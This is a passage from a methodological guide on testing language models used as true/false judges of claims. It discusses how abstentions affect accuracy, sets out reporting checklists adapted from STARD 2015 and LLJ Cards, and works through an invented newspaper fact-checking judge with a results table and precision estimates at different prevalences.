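In the headline experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 got three of the 20 true headlines right and four wrong, and was "unsure" about 13. It got 18 of the 20 false ones right and was unsure about two. Its accuracy depends on what "unsure" counts as:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Accuracy on true headlines | Accuracy on false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15% | 90% |
| Left out | 43% | 100% |
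| Acceptable | 80% | 100% |

All three treatments are in use, under various names. Qazi and colleagues call accuracy without the abstentions "selective accuracy" and accuracy with abstentions counted as acceptable "abstention-friendly accuracy". They also report a "certainty rate", the share of claims that received a definite verdict.

Whether abstentions count as errors can change which judge looks better. In their tests, GPT-4o had a selective accuracy of up to 89% but sometimes gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of claims. The much smaller Llama-2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. At roughly those rates, GPT-4o would get 36 of 100 claims right and 4 wrong, while Llama would get 53 right and 35 wrong. Llama scores higher if abstentions count as errors, but GPT-4o scores much higher if they are left out.

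Another drawback of leaving out abstentions is that each judge is marked on a different set of items, and a cautious judge may have answered only the easy ones. Qazi and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the claims that every model had judged. Counting abstentions as acceptable instead would give 100% to a judge that always answers "unsure".

It is better to count an abstention according to what happens to the item next. In a literature review, a person reads any paper that the model couldn't classify, so Madeyski and colleagues treat these papers as if the model had selected them. On a website that labels only false claims, an "unsure" has the same effect as accepting the claim.

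If an abstention leads to a different outcome from either verdict, it can have its own penalty. ChatGPT made four errors and abstained 15 times on the 40 headlines. If a wrong verdict is more than about six times as bad as an "unsure", answering "unsure" to all 40 would have been better.

Technical failures belong in a separate column from deliberate abstentions. In their study of feedback on student code, Jain and colleagues found that smaller models failed to return a usable label more often than larger ones. Dropping the items without usable labels would hide this weakness.

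### What to print

Medicine has had a standard for such reports since 2003. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Most of them carry over easily to AI judges:

| Minimum report for an AI judge | Closest STARD items |
|---|---|
| What the judge is for, and what happens after a flag | 3, 27 |
| Counts of flagged, accepted and undecided items, separately for true and false items | 23 |
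| Detection rate and false-positive rate, with 95% intervals | 24 |
| Number of abstentions and failures, and how the rates treat them | 15, 16 |
| Model version, settings, full prompt and threshold, and whether the tester fixed the threshold beforehand | 10a, 12a |
| Where the items came from, who checked the labels, and whether they had seen the verdicts | 6–9, 10b, 13b |
| Results for each kind of true and false item | 17, 21a, 21b |
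| Expected precision at stated prevalences | None |

STARD accepts precision as a measure of accuracy, but none of its checklist items requires an estimate of precision at prevalences other than the test set's. That estimate is essential for an AI judge because false statements often make up half of a test set but seldom half of a real stream of content.

STARD item 21a, on severity of disease, corresponds to how subtle the fakes are. Item 21b, on other conditions among people without the disease, corresponds to true statements that look false. STARD also requires a diagram showing how many people entered the study and how many dropped out. In a test of an AI judge, this diagram would show how many ambiguous statements the tester removed.

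*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a more recent guide, sets out 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. They cover the model's version and date of access, the final prompts, the limitations, and the other models and prompts the tester tried. Reporting the other prompts matters because the best of 20 prompts on one test set will probably do worse on the next. None of the questions specifically covers separate error rates on true and false items, so the guide can supplement the STARD list but can't replace it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also says that publications should include the prompts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a version of STARD for tests that use AI.

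The report should describe in some detail where the items came from. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a label based on how an item was made can be correct but useless for testing a judge, because the item's wording may reveal the label. The report should therefore include the score of a simple program that uses only the wording.

Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that people follow it. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations showing that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the original STARD list appeared. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only seven of the 29 papers on literature screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined gave complete counts. Editors and buyers may get complete counts more often if they refuse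 to consider a score without them.

### A report on an invented judge

Suppose a newspaper wants a judge to check claims that its readers send in. The description could be this short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Flags claims for an editor to check; readers never see the flags |
| Judge | A commercial language model, with its exact version and date of access; web search off |
| Prompt | "Rate from 0 to 100 how likely this claim is to be false, or answer 'not enough information'." |
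| Threshold | Flags scores above 70; fixed beforehand on 200 other claims |
| False items | 100 false claims from readers; 200 true reports in which a model altered one fact |
| True items | 200 claims from routine news; 200 true claims that readers had sent in because they doubted them |
| Labels | Two editors checked every claim before seeing any verdicts and removed 23 ambiguous ones |
| Clues in the wording | A word-counting program had a balanced accuracy of 56% |
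| Abstentions | Stay in the totals and do not count as flags; no technical failures |

The results need one more table:

| Kind of claim | Flagged | Accepted | No verdict | Share flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, from readers | 78 | 16 | 6 | 78% (69–85%) |
| False, one fact altered | 184 | 12 | 4 | 92% (87–95%) |
| All false claims | 262 | 28 | 10 | 87% (83–91%) |
| True, routine news | 6 | 186 | 8 | 3% (1–6%) |
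| True, doubted by readers | 34 | 138 | 28 | 17% (12–23%) |
| All true claims | 40 | 324 | 36 | 10% (7–13%) |

The expected precision should come from the rows for readers' claims, because they match the intended use. With a detection rate of 78% and a false-positive rate of 17%, the share of flags that are right would be 82% if half of the readers' claims were false, 53% if a fifth were, and 19% if one in twenty were. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone means the 53% figure could be anywhere from 46% to 61%.

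A salesperson could truthfully quote from the same table that the judge flagged 92% of altered news reports and 3% of routine news. Those rates would give a precision of 88% when a fifth of claims are false, but readers rarely send in such items. An advertisement with room for only one sentence could say that the judge flagged 78% of readers' false claims and 17% of their true ones, and gave no verdict on 6% of the false claims and 14% of the true ones.
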